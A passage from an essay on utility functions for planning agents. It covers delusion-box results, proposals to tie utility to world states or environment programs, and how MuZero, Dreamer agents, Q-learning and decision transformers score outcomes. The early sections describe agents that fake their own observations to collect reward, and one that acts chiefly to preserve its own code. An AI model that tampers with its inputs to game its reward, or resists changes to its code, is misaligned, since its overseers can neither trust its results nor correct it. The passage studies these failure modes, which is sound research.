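The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence. Its weights halve with each step of delay, so it prefers to reach its goal early. If three faked observations would satisfy the goal, and reaching it without the box takes ten steps, then by Ring and Orseau's inequality the agent uses the box once $p$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%.

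The argument for the prediction-seeking agent depends on how many mistakes it makes while learning. An agent makes up to about $n$ wrong predictions before it identifies an environment with prior probability $2^{-n}$. It makes fewer mistakes discovering that there is a box than learning the whole complicated world behind it. Once it has discovered the box, it can program a monotonous sequence and never make another mistake.

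The knowledge-seeking agent does best when its observations rule out many of the environments it thought possible. It can learn little from a box that runs the agent's own program, but it can still learn from the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau give this argument for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave the same way. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because several of the arguments fall short of proofs.

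The deluded reward-seeking agent can still observe the world, because it needs to change only the part of the observation that carries the reward. The other two deluded agents have to overwrite the observations themselves, so they can no longer observe the world. Ring and Orseau also considered a setting in which the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, an optimal reward-seeking agent with a box then acts exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its code, because only a change to its code could end its stream of perfect rewards.

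All four agents can score any history they imagine, so an internal utility function does not protect an agent from the box. When the reward-seeking agent considers a future with the box switched on, its world model correctly predicts that the rewards would come from the box, and its utility function correctly gives that future a high score. The designers wanted something else, but they defined utility in terms of observations because those were what the agent had.

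### Observations or world states

One could instead make utility depend on the world that produces the observations. Millidge compares the two options by trying to design a utility function for a machine meant to fill the reachable universe with paperclips.

If the function takes observations as input, its designers have to know what a universe full of paperclips would look like, and new or broken sensors would break the function. If it scores only the current observation, the machine also gets no credit for clips it isn't looking at, so it would stare at paperclips and lose utility whenever it turned away to make more. A function on whole histories, such as Heinisch's, can give credit for a thousand clips the machine counted last week. But it needs some theory of what has happened to them since, which already amounts to estimating the state of the world.

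If the function takes the machine's estimate of the world state as input, it can count clips that are out of sight. It can also keep working after the sensors change, provided the machine learns how the new sensors relate to the old state. But as the machine learns, it may start to represent the world in a completely different way, and a function written for its first set of concepts would no longer apply. To avoid this, designers would have to understand in advance how a future machine, perhaps far more capable than they are, will represent the world. Millidge thinks that is probably impossible for complex goals, though he admits he can't prove it, and he concludes that such machines will have to learn their utility functions.

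### Utility computed from an inferred model

Hibbard had proposed a way around the problem of changing concepts. The designers write the utility function as a specification, and the agent looks for something that matches it in whatever model of the world it has learned. He introduces the idea with an example about his dogs. He cannot see them but is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he believes they are resting because he cannot hear them. He judges that they are reasonably happy based on his mental model of them, though he inferred that model from observations. Because he wants the dogs to be well, he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make that model inaccurate.

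In Hibbard's formal version, the agent spends a training period learning about its environment and settles on the single most probable program $q_0$. That program has hidden internal states, and $z$ stands for a history of them. The utility of a history of actions and observations is then

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h,z),$$

the average of the utilities of the possible hidden histories, weighted by how probable each is given $h$.

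The simpler of his two examples has an environment with one bit, $s$, which is redrawn at random every four steps. At each step the agent makes a guess and can switch a delusion box on or off. The agent observes $s$ when the box is off and a value of its own choosing when the box is on. It scores 1 whenever its previous guess equals "the environment variable that is observed", and 0 otherwise.

During training, the agent sometimes switches the box on for a step or two and then off again. The old value always comes back. Something other than the observation must therefore have stored it, so the learned model contains a separate variable for $s$, and the specification matches that variable. By Hibbard's count, the agent can predict $s$ on three of every four steps and is right half the time on the fourth, so its average utility is

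$$\frac{3+0.5}{4} = 0.875.$$

If it always leaves the box on, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. It therefore has a reason to keep looking at the world.

A second agent in the same environment scores 1 whenever its previous guess equals its *observation*. It can switch the box on, make it display its last guess, and score 1 at every step. Since 1 is more than 0.875, it leaves the box on forever. The two agents can have the same world model and planner, and they behave differently only because one utility function refers to a variable in the model and the other to an input.

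The first agent can still use the box in this example. Once it knows the four-step rhythm, it needs only one look after each draw, and it loses nothing by using the box on the other steps. It needs that one look because the world is unpredictable. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model has no further use for observations. He presents his results as a demonstration by examples and does not claim a proof for a broad class of agents.

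Hibbard's agent can evaluate any imagined history, including parts of the world it would not see, but it scores that history using its own model, which may be wrong. If training had ended before the agent ever tried the box, its simplest model might have treated $s$ and the observation as one variable, and the specification would then have matched the wrong thing. A specification may also match nothing, or several things. To use "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", an agent has to recognize John Smith and tell whether he is healthy. If it finds no match, it fails or keeps searching. Hibbard accepts that designers cannot write such a function for an environment they know nothing about, but he thinks they know enough about the physical world.

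### Utility over environment programs

Mennen dispensed with the matching step by letting the utility function take the environment program itself as input. AIXI already considers every program that fits its history. In the original rule, all programs that return the same percepts also return the same rewards, so the sum of rewards can stand outside the sum over programs. Mennen moved it inside and then replaced it with a utility that may differ from program to program:

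$$\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\dots a_m)=o_1\dots o_m} U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

A program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens, including what the agent never observes. As an example, Mennen wrote in a comment under *Save the princess* that an agent could care whether the machine that runs the world prints zeros on a stretch of tape the agent cannot see.

This agent can tell the rescue from the video game, at least in imagination. Suppose two programs return the same observations of a grateful princess. In the first, which is 100 bits long, she is a person who has been in danger. In the second, which is 102 bits long, she is a picture on a screen. The first program is two bits shorter, so it gets four times the weight. If the rescue is worth 1 in the first program and 0 in the second, the history is worth 0.8. The agent has a reason to take any action that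 would make the first program's version of events more likely.

Mennen claimed that this formulation removes any danger of the agent tampering with its inputs to get a high score. Heinisch replied in the comments that somebody still has to specify which combinations of programs and actions contain delusion boxes, so the problem remains the same. Mennen answered that AIXI already considers both the program that really does something and the program that only imitates its output. That is true, but Heinisch was asking about the utilities, and somebody still has to write a function that can take any program and tell whether it contains a princess.

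In *Save the princess*, Heinisch proved that utilities on histories and utilities on programs can express the same preferences. A utility on histories can be treated as a utility on programs that ignores the program. To convert a utility on programs into one on histories, one averages it over all programs that fit the history, as in the calculation that gave 0.8. The same conversion turned Alice's concern for a distant child into a function on her own history. The agent chooses the same actions either way, but the average requires dividing by the total weight of the fitting programs, which no computer can calculate exactly. Heinisch tentatively preferred utilities on programs because they can avoid this step.

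She also offered a proof that no agent of this kind will build a delusion box if its utility function is "well-specified". Her proof assumes that the designers identified every environment in which a given action would build the box, and scored the action accordingly. The proof therefore shows that a correct specification would be enough, but not how to write one.

Even with a correct specification, the agent can still be wrong about the world. If the two programs with the princess return the same observations whatever the agent does, no experience will change their relative weights. The agent will keep believing that it is four times as likely to have saved a person as a picture, only because one program is two bits shorter.

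A commenter on Heinisch's essay raised a more practical difficulty. If the world is at least as complex as the agent, the agent's mixture contains only approximations of it. The agent selects these because they predict its observations well, but they may be poor models for judging utility. A model of a hospital could predict every reading on the monitors and leave out the pain of patients who are not connected to a monitor. Even a planner with a perfect utility function on programs would then be evaluating worlds in which that pain does not exist.

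Mennen also found a case in which an agent evaluates all its options correctly and still does as badly as possible. An agent that lives forever can choose $a$ or $b$ at each step. If it first chooses $b$ at step $n$, its utility is $1 - 1/n$, and if it never chooses $b$, its utility is 0. No policy is best, because choosing $b$ one step later always gives more utility, so the agent chooses $a$ forever and gets 0. Mennen excludes such cases with a continuity condition like the one Wyeth and Hutter impose. For utility functions that violate the condition, he suggests that the agent should fix a tiny shortfall at the start, pick a policy within that distance of the supremum of the attainable utilities, and stick to it.

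### The true environment as a further argument

Wyeth, who with Hutter extended AIXI to general utility functions on histories, has since suggested a utility function $u(h,\mu)$ that takes the true environment $\mu$ as a second argument. He grants that an ordinary utility function on histories can represent the agent's expected valuation of the world given its percepts. But the second argument makes explicit what the agent values about the world and how hard that is to compute, which a function of histories alone does not.

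The agent does not know $\mu$, so it cannot look up the utility of a history. But it can evaluate $u(h,\nu)$ for each environment $\nu$ it considers possible and average the results, weighted by the probability of each environment. Its position is similar to that of Mennen's agent in this respect. The function is internal because the agent can score every pair of history and candidate environment. However, $\mu$ determines which score is true, and the agent may never find out which one that is.

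The two proposals differ when the environment involves chance. Mennen's programs are deterministic, so a program and the agent's actions together determine every event, whereas Wyeth's $\mu$ may include randomness. Suppose a coin toss in another room decides whether a stranger recovers from an illness, and the agent never receives any evidence of the result. The same history and environment are then compatible with both outcomes, so $u(h,\mu)$ has to give them the same score. Wyeth raises this as a doubt about his own proposal, since unobserved random events may affect other conscious beings. He also leaves open whether such an agent would still sometimes seek percepts that are good in most of the environments it considers but bad in the real one. He expects that being able to simulate each candidate environment would help, but lists proving this as an open problem.

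## The argument that planning requires an internal utility function

The driver needed three utilities before she set out, and she could not get them from any forecast of the roads. Her case suggests a general argument about planners.

### The premises

1. Planning compares alternative actions by their predicted consequences.
2. The comparison requires a ranking of those consequences from better to worse.
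3. At most one of the alternatives becomes actual, and only after the agent has chosen.
4. A score that exists only for actual histories therefore cannot supply the ranking when the agent needs it.
5. So the agent must be able to rank histories that have not happened, which takes an internal utility function.

Lines 1 to 3 are premises, and lines 4 and 5 are supposed to follow from them.

The courier shows how the argument works. He has the driver's world model but not her table of utilities, so he can get only as far as

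$$EU(a) = 0.8\,u(h_1) + 0.2\,u(h_2), \qquad EU(b) = u(h_3),$$

with three unknown numbers. If he takes the valley road, he learns in the evening that $u(h_3)$ is 3, and he learns nothing about the pass. If he takes the pass, he learns either $u(h_1)$ or $u(h_2)$, and nothing about the valley. The payment comes after the choice and never covers both roads.

By definition, an internal utility function scores every history the agent can represent, whereas the argument requires scores only for the histories the agent compares. Three scores would be enough for the courier. But a planner that generates alternatives as it plans cannot tell in advance which histories it will have to score. It needs a procedure that can score any history it generates, which in practice is close to meeting the definition.

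### Goals and side effects

The claim that planning compares consequences is nearly true by definition, though some planners do not compare anything. A route finder may accept the first route that arrives by six o'clock. It still has to test each route it considers, and that test is a utility function with two values, applied to imagined journeys. The rest of the argument applies to it unchanged.

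An agent may also have to consider more consequences than its goal suggests. In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock holds that agents evaluate plans by all their possible effects, and that an agent must evaluate its whole set of plans as one package. Suppose the driver also has to collect a parcel this week from a village on the valley road, and avoiding a separate trip is worth 2 to her. That raises the value of the valley road to 5, while the pass is still worth 4. To find out that the valley road is now better, she has to score imagined histories that last a week instead of an afternoon.

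### Whether a ranking is enough

A ranking contains less information than a utility function because it has no numbers. When every action has one certain consequence, a ranking is all the agent needs. If the pass is certain to be open, the driver takes it because she prefers arriving early to arriving late.

A ranking can also be enough when chance is involved. Suppose the valley road floods on 30% of days, and a flood means the same cold night in the car. The pass gives her an 80% chance of arriving early, and the valley gives her none. Her chance of arriving at all that day is 80% by the pass and 70% by the valley. For each possible result, the pass is at least as likely as the valley to lead to that result or a better one, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance. Every utility function consistent with her ranking therefore gives the pass a higher expected utility.

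Without the floods, neither road dominates. The pass is more likely to get her there early, and the valley is more likely to get her there that day. So her choice depends, as in her first calculation, on how much worse the night in the snow is, which her ranking does not include.

A rule that uses only the ranking, such as choosing the action more likely to turn out better, ignores how much better or worse the outcomes are. The pass turns out better than the valley on 80% of days, so this rule always picks the pass, even if the driver would die in the snow. The rule can also produce preferences that form a cycle. Suppose there are three roads, each with three equally likely and independent results, and the nine results are ranked from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). Road A leads to 2, 4 or 9, road B to 1, 6 or 8, and road C to 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability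 5/9, so whichever road the agent considers, it prefers another under this rule.

A ranking of gambles would be enough, but such a ranking already determines numerical utilities. The driver would find the two roads equally good if the pass had a 23/30 chance of being open. On a scale where the night in the car is 0 and an early arrival is 1, the late arrival is therefore worth 23/30, or about 0.767. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives utilities from preferences in this way. When outcomes depend on chance, then, line 2 has to require a ranking of gambles, which amounts to a utility function for an agent that satisfies their axioms.

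### Buying scores before the choice

Someone playing a video game can save the game, try one door, then reload and try the other. The claim that only one alternative becomes actual, and only after the choice, is false for her, because she can get a score for each door from trial runs before the run that counts.

Suppose the courier's employer gives him an exact simulator that shows the payment at the end of each practice journey. If he knows nothing about the weather, he has to estimate the pass's average payment from repeated runs. Each run over the pass pays 10 or −20, with a standard deviation of 12. The true average is 4 and the valley pays 3, so he needs about 390 runs to reduce the chance that his estimate falls below 3 to 5%. If he already knows that the pass is open with probability 0.8, he only has to see each payment once, which takes a little over five runs on the pass, on average,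 and one through the valley. The world model saves him hundreds of runs, but he still needs a few to learn the payments.

The simulator avoids the third premise without refuting the conclusion. A device that returns the payment for any journey the courier enters is a black box he can query, and so a form of internal utility function. Millidge describes a similar arrangement as the most common solution in model-based reinforcement learning (the kind that uses a world model). The planner imagines observations and calls the environment's reward function to score them. This works because programmers wrote the environment and can run its reward function on any input, whereas a robot in a real kitchen has no such function to call.

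Trial runs in the real world also cause real losses, since a courier who tries the pass in snow actually loses the 20. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, likewise note that with a partly trained physical robot, it is hard to guarantee safety, reset the scene after each attempt and provide rewards in real time.

### Values at the edge of the search

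A planner with a value function doesn't have to imagine any history to its end. When the driver could turn back at the foot of the pass, she calculated the value of the pass from four complete histories. She could have stopped imagining at the foot of the pass if she had a value function that assigned 10 to being there with the pass open and −2 to being there with it snowed up. The probability-weighted average would still be 7.6.

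So a planner doesn't need utilities for complete histories, but it must be able to evaluate things it only imagines. The driver, for example, needs a value for snow that may never fall.

A value function also differs from a utility function in that it depends on what the agent can do, not just on what it wants. For the driver, finding snow at the foot of the pass has a value of −2 because she can turn back, which has a utility of −2. If a landslide closes the road behind her, that value falls to −20, although her utilities haven't changed. A planner that has utilities can recompute the value from them, but one that has only stored values has to learn the new number some other way. An agent that stores values for its available actions doesn't need to imagine anything, but then it is no longer planning.

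### The strong and the weak conclusion

"Internal utility function" in line 5 is ambiguous. On a strong reading, a planner must have its true utility function, the one by which its conduct should be judged. On a weak reading, it must have some function that it can evaluate on the histories it imagines, and that function may be wrong. The premises support only the weak reading, because they require the planner to rank imagined histories but not to rank them correctly.

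Suppose the courier guesses the payments. He values an early arrival at 8, a late one at 4 and a night in the snow at −15. This makes the pass worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 15 = 3.4 and the valley road worth 4, so he takes the valley road. His planning is sound, but he earns 3, while the driver would have earned 4 on average.

The pass is the better choice by the true payments if the probability that it is open is above 0.767, but by his numbers that probability has to exceed 19/23, or about 0.826. So his guess leads him to the wrong road only when the true probability lies between these figures, as 0.8 does. If the pass were open nine days in ten, he would choose the same road as the driver, even though all three of his numbers are wrong.

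The strong conclusion needs the further premise that the planner must choose correctly in every possible gamble over its histories, but no actual planner faces every possible gamble. Under that premise, the planner's function could differ from the true utility only in its zero point and unit, because any other difference would make it choose wrongly in some gamble.

A commenter under Millidge's post argues that an agent whose utility function has broken would presumably keep functioning in pursuit of some bizarre goal, because decisions that are optimal for any utility function are coherent.

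The weak conclusion also leaves open who does the evaluating. The courier could describe the possible journeys to his employer over the telephone and let her pick a road. The payments would still be external to him, but the two of them together could plan, because he can predict the journeys and she can score them.

### Millidge's utility oracle

Millidge's Python sketch of a planner assumes a utility oracle, a built-in function that can score any state of the world. After trying to design one for a paperclip maximizer, he concludes that any agent people build for a complicated goal must use a learned function $u_\theta(x)$ instead. A learning process fits the parameters $\theta$ to examples of states $x$ paired with utilities, which the environment or the designers provide.

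In his view, this affects planners more than agents that have condensed their experience into a policy. Both kinds may rely on learned rewards, but a planner has to score any hypothetical situation its world model produces, including ones unlike anything in the examples.

The weak conclusion is that a planner needs some function it can evaluate. Millidge adds the engineering claim that people cannot write this function, so the planner has to learn it. There are exceptions, such as chess and Go, whose rules already provide the function. Hibbard offered another alternative to learning the function, which is to match a written specification to the variables of a learned world model. In a footnote, Millidge considers a similar approach in which designers write a function in human concepts and then map it onto the agent's representations. He argues that if the agent learns the mapping from examples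 with rewards, the result is a learned utility function with an extra part. He is right, but Hibbard's agent learns its model from actions and observations and needs no rewards to find the match. The more serious doubt is whether Hibbard's method extends to large worlds, since his simpler example has only one hidden bit.

A learned utility function can keep changing as the agent has new experiences. Millidge sees this as an advantage because designers could correct the function after deployment by giving the agent more data. He also expects the function to generalize about as well as the agent's other knowledge, since the same kind of neural network would learn both. He allows that utilities might be harder to learn, but sees no clear evidence that they are. But the function may also drift from what its designers wanted, and it has to grow with the world model, or the agent will imagine situations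 it has no good way to score.

A planner that knows its utility function will change has to use its present function to score complete histories and the later function to predict its own later moves. A commenter under Heinisch's essay *universal agents and utility functions* gives an example in which an agent sends A or B, and then A or B again. By its present function, AA is worth 10, AB −1, BA 0 and BB 1. The agent knows that a program will exchange the values of AA and AB before its second move. If it sends A first, it will then send B, and the result is AB, which it now ranks last. If it sends B first, it will send B again and get 1, so it should start with B. An agent that ignored the change would send A, expecting 10, and end up with −1. Heinisch calls such an agent dynamically inconsistent, because it plans for opportunities that it predictably will not take.

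Millidge also disputes the common argument that we should expect consistent utility functions because adversaries can exploit anyone whose preferences are circular. The number of situations grows almost exponentially with the complexity of the world, so keeping a function consistent across all of them takes too much computing. Finding the inconsistencies also takes the adversary a lot of computing, and an agent can stop trading with anyone it keeps losing to. The argument from planning does not require global consistency, since a planner compares only a few histories at a time.

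### How game-playing programs score what they imagine

The designers of game-playing programs have described in detail how their planners score imagined moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and its successor MuZero learned the same games without being given the rules. DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 belong to a line of agents that practice inside their own world models.

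| Planner | Score for imagined steps | Score where imagining stops | Where the scores come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Rules of chess, at the end of a game | Handcrafted formula | Programmers |
| AlphaZero | Simulator, at the end of a game | Learned value function | Rules and results of its own games |
| MuZero | Learned reward model | Learned value function | Results of its own games |
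| DreamerV3 | Learned reward model | Learned value function | Rewards in its own play |
| Dreamer 4 | Learned reward model | Learned value function | Labeled recordings of human play |

The change from AlphaZero to MuZero comes close to a test of the strong conclusion. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain that when AlphaZero's search reaches a final position, it stops and takes the result from a simulator that contains the rules. AlphaZero therefore has the true utility of every game that ends within its search, and an estimate for the others. MuZero has no simulator, so it uses its own predicted value everywhere, and its search may continue past checkmate.

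MuZero consists of three learned functions. The first turns the recent past, such as the latest board positions, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and returns a value for that state and a probability for each move. MuZero uses these functions to evaluate possible moves without predicting what it would observe after them. The hidden state need not contain enough information to redraw the board.

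It scores an imagined path of $l$ steps by

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r_l + \gamma^{l} v_l,$$

where each $r$ is a predicted reward and $v_l$ is the predicted value at the point where the path stops. Suppose that in a video game it imagines three actions with predicted rewards of 0, 10 and 0, and a value of 50 after them. With the program's discount of 0.997, the path is worth about 9.97 + 49.55 = 59.5, and more than four fifths of that comes from the value function. MuZero explores 800 such paths for each move in a board game and 50 in an Atari video game, concentrating on moves that have done well so far. It then favors the move it has explored most often.

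MuZero learned to make all of these predictions from games it had actually played. During training, Schrittwieser and colleagues took stretches of recorded play, had the program predict five steps ahead, and adjusted it so that its predictions came closer to the rewards and results that had followed. The true score was available only for actual histories, but training on those scores produced a function that MuZero can apply to imagined moves.

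MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. On 57 Atari games it beat R2D2, the best earlier program, which had no world model. So a planner without an exact test for checkmate can play as well as one with such a test, which counts heavily against the strong conclusion. However, MuZero received the true result of every game it played and trained on a million batches of examples. It would have had much less to learn from if it had pursued a goal whose true score it seldom or never received.

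The quality of the predictions limited how much planning could achieve. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to ten seconds per move in Go, a hundred times as long as in training, and it still played as well as a program searching with a perfect simulator. In the Atari games, searching more than about 100 paths brought no further improvement, and they suspect this was because the learned model was less accurate in those games.

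### Planning by practice in imagination

DreamerV3 makes its comparisons during training and not at the moment of action. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, built it from three neural networks. The world model predicts what comes next, including the reward and whether the episode continues. The critic is a value function, and the actor is a policy. The agent plays and stores its experience, from which the world model learns. Starting from stored moments, the actor and the world model then produce imagined sequences 16 steps long. The return assigned to step $t$ of such a sequence is

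$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big), \qquad R_T = v_T,$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v_t$ is the critic's value, $c_t$ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat imagined actions that returned more than the critic expected.

With a discount of 0.997 and the same reward at every step, the first 16 steps contribute less than 5% of the total discounted reward, and the critic has to estimate the rest. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier version of the work, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested the agent on collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to do this, while 16 steps last 0.8 seconds. The agent's evaluation of whether an imagined sequence is good or bad for finding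 a diamond therefore has to come almost entirely from the critic.

The same design has worked outside games. In *Dream to Fly* (2025), a drone learned to fly from camera images using DreamerV3, again with 16 imagined steps and a critic to estimate the rewards after that.

Hafner and colleagues noticed that randomly initialized reward predictors and critics could delay learning by predicting large rewards at the start of training. They set the output weights of both to zero, so that every imagined sequence gets the same score at first.

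DreamerV3 outperformed specialized programs across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. In Minecraft, every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, without learning from human recordings. Hafner estimated in Scientific American (2025) that DreamerV3 takes about nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, while an expert takes 20 to 30 minutes.

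In the 2023 version, Hafner and colleagues also tested which learning signals shape the agent's internal representations. On 14 tasks, they blocked either the reward and value signals or the input-reconstruction signals from influencing those representations. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signals. The agent learns about its world mainly by predicting what it perceives, and its reward model computes scores from the resulting representation. Similarly, the driver's calculation took probabilities from one source and utilities from another.

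DreamerV3's actor chooses each move without looking ahead. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) classes its agent, Simulus, which also predicts rewards and returns, among "planning-free" world models. By Sutton and Barto's broader definition, DreamerV3 does plan, because it uses a model to improve its policy. The disagreement is about when planning takes place. DreamerV3 needs a function to score imagined sequences during training, but after training the actor would choose the same moves even if the reward model and the critic were deleted.

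### Learning the score from other people's histories

Dreamer 4 never receives a score for anything it does itself. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it without giving it access to Minecraft, using 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors. The recordings contained no rewards, but they included notes of events, which Hafner and colleagues used to define 20 tasks and mark when a player completed one.

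In training, the world model first learned to predict the videos from the players' actions. The agent then learned to imitate the players and to predict the marked rewards. Finally, the agent practiced on imagined sequences generated by the world model. The reward model scored each sequence, and a value function estimated the rewards that would follow.

Hafner and colleagues took two precautions to keep the goal from influencing the world model's predictions. They designed the network so that the current task could affect the choice of actions but not the prediction of what those actions lead to. They also excluded recordings selected for successful play from the world model's training at this stage, because these would have made its predictions too optimistic.

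In imagined practice, the policy learns only from whether a sequence's return was above or below the value function's estimate, not from the size of the difference. Hafner and colleagues chose this method to give equal weight to tasks with different scales of reward. It resembles the rule of choosing whatever is more likely to turn out better, and it has a similar weakness, because a rare disaster counts for no more than a small disappointment. A ranking of histories would still not be enough to run the method, because the expected return is an average, which can only be calculated from numbers.

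Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in the real game, in 1,000 episodes of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%. A rival agent, made by training Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 to imitate the same recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Comparing Dreamer 4 before and after its practice in imagination is more informative, because the world model and the recordings were the same. Practice made the agent more successful and faster, and it helped most with the hardest items. The learned scores must therefore have contained information about the tasks that imitation alone had not used.

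*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey since updated to cover Dreamer 4, attributes the result to a world model accurate enough for the agent to practice on imagined experience alone. However, the larger model takes longer to generate each imagined sequence.

People still did part of the planning. During the test, Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of prompts, each specifying the next task. Its reward model could score imagined progress on the current task, but Hafner and colleagues had worked out the order of tasks that leads to a diamond.

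## Choosing well without scoring imagined histories

Suppose the courier stops planning. He makes the same delivery every day, writes down his pay and mostly takes the road that has paid better so far. He doesn't need a weather forecast or a score for any journey he hasn't made. The argument that planning requires an internal utility function doesn't apply to him, because he doesn't predict consequences.

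### Learning from payments alone

Let $Q(a)$ be the value the courier has stored for the pass. After each trip over it, he moves this value part of the way towards the payment $r$:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a)).$$

The bracketed term is the error in his stored value, and the step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the error he corrects. Suppose his stored value starts at 0 and $\alpha = 0.1$. The pass is open on his first trip and he earns 10, so the error is 10 and the value rises to 1. On the second trip he meets snow and loses 20, so the error is −21 and the value falls to −1.1.

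If a journey has several steps, the payment may come only at the end. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, then fills the gap with the best value stored for the situation the agent has just reached:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $s$ is the old situation and $s'$ the new one. Q-learning is one of the temporal-difference methods, which, as Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, estimate such errors from samples of the environment.

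In this example, the courier can again turn back at the foot of the pass, and there is no discounting. He has stored a value of 4 for setting out towards the pass. For the foot of the pass, he has stored 10 for going on when the road is open and −2 for turning back when there is snow. If he arrives and finds the road open, the error is 10 − 4 = 6, and the value of setting out rises to 4.6 before anyone has paid him. If he finds snow, the error is −6 and the value falls to 3.4. Over many days, the value comes to fluctuate around 7.6, the figure the driver got from expectimax. The courier never estimates the probability of snow, which the driver needed for her calculation.

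This rule takes the maximum of the numbers he has stored for a situation he is actually in. His table has a value for each road, but it doesn't let him score a particular journey, such as one where the pass is open and the customer is away.

### The cost of experience

The pass pays 4 on average with a standard deviation of 12, and the valley road always pays 3. After $n$ trips over the pass, the average payment has a standard error of $12/\sqrt{n}$. For the difference of 1 between the roads to equal two standard errors,

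$$\frac{12}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad n = 24^2 = 576.$$

That is more than a year and a half of daily trips, and on about 115 of them he spends the night in the car. The driver, who knows the utilities and the chance of snow, can choose correctly on the first day.

These figures assume that he gives all his payments equal weight in the average. With a fixed step size of 0.1, older payments count for less, and the stored value keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 2.8 however long he works, and will often fall below 3. He would need a step size of about 0.0035 to match the precision of 576 averaged trips, and the value would then take hundreds of trips to rise from zero.

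He also has to keep trying the road that looks worse. Suppose he tries each road once and from then on always takes the one with the higher average. He has a one in five chance of meeting snow on his first trip over the pass. If he does, his average for the pass is −20, and he never goes back to find out that he was unlucky.

This kind of learning cannot help with a one-time decision unlike anything the agent has done before. A patient who must accept or refuse a single operation learns the result only after deciding. Other people's results can help, since 576 couriers who each make one trip and pool their payment records know as much as one courier who makes all 576 trips. But someone has to judge whether the cases are alike. Payments for summer trips may be a poor guide to a trip in January.

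### Doing what successful agents did

Another way to use recorded experience is to look at what people did when things went well. Chen, Lu and colleagues applied this idea in 2021 when they introduced decision transformers. They trained a sequence-predicting network on recorded play, labeling each moment with the total reward that followed. To make the network act, one gives it a high total and has it predict the next action.

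By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action $a$ given success $G$ is

$$P(a \mid h, G) = \frac{P(a \mid h)\,P(G \mid h, a)}{P(G \mid h)}.$$

The first factor is how often the recorded agents took the action, and the second is how often it led to success.

Suppose a ledger records 1,000 journeys by other couriers. In 900 of them the courier took the pass, arriving early 720 times and getting stuck in snow 180 times. The other 100 couriers went through the valley, and all arrived late in the day. If success means arriving the same day, 720 of the 820 successful journeys went over the pass. A courier who imitates the successful journeys therefore takes the pass 88% of the time, although only 80% of the journeys over the pass succeeded, compared with all of those through the valley.

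If success means a payment of 10, he always takes the pass, because no valley journey ever paid that much. He would do the same if the pass were open only one day in a hundred, because the few journeys in the ledger that paid 10 would still all have gone over the pass. His average payment would then be −19.7. Conditioning on a payment of 10 picks out the journeys made when the pass happened to be open, but it doesn't make the pass more likely to be open on his next journey.

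A reader's comment under *On Goal-Models*, an online essay about describing agents' goals, discusses decision transformers as a toy model. The commenter finds that they do a decent job with little compute but lists several faults, including that they don't reliably choose the action most likely to bring about the outcome they are conditioned on.

They also don't distinguish causation from correlation. Suppose the couriers in the ledger asked a shepherd about the weather and took the pass only when he said it was open. Every recorded trip over the pass paid 10, so an imitator who doesn't know about the shepherd takes the pass every day and meets snow one day in five.

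Their choices also depend on how they implicitly expect to act later. If the recorded couriers never turned back at the snow, the pass looks more dangerous than it is for a courier who would turn back. The commenter notes that fully correcting this fault amounts to searching the tree of possible futures.

Whether the agent can evaluate the condition as a goal depends on the condition's form. The courier could test any journey he imagines against "Parcel delivered by six o'clock", so that goal is internal to him. But if he has only seen a payment of 10 as an entry in the ledger, he can use the number to pick out a group of past journeys without being able to tell whether a new one would earn it. According to the commenter, a decision transformer has no utility function, and one can't necessarily even query it for the probability of its goal.

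The two roads can still be compared from the recorded choices. The pass accounts for 90% of all journeys in the ledger but 87.8% of the successful ones, while the valley's share rises from 10% to 12.2%. Dividing each road's share of successful journeys by its share of all journeys gives 0.976 for the pass and 1.22 for the valley. The first ratio is 0.8 times the second, which is exactly how likely the pass is to succeed relative to the valley. An agent that took the road with the higher ratio would choose the valley, but the usual method only imitates.

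*On Goal-Models* describes another way to act without scoring outcomes. A rocket locked on a target keeps checking whether it is on course and corrects its path, without ever calculating how bad a miss in any given direction would be. The essay suggests that intelligent agents may steer in a similar way when they are close to their goals. A student who wants to run a large company one day is too far from that goal to steer towards it, and first has to choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed.

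### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI searches for the best action at every future step it considers. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) replace most of that search with a prediction of what the agent will do.

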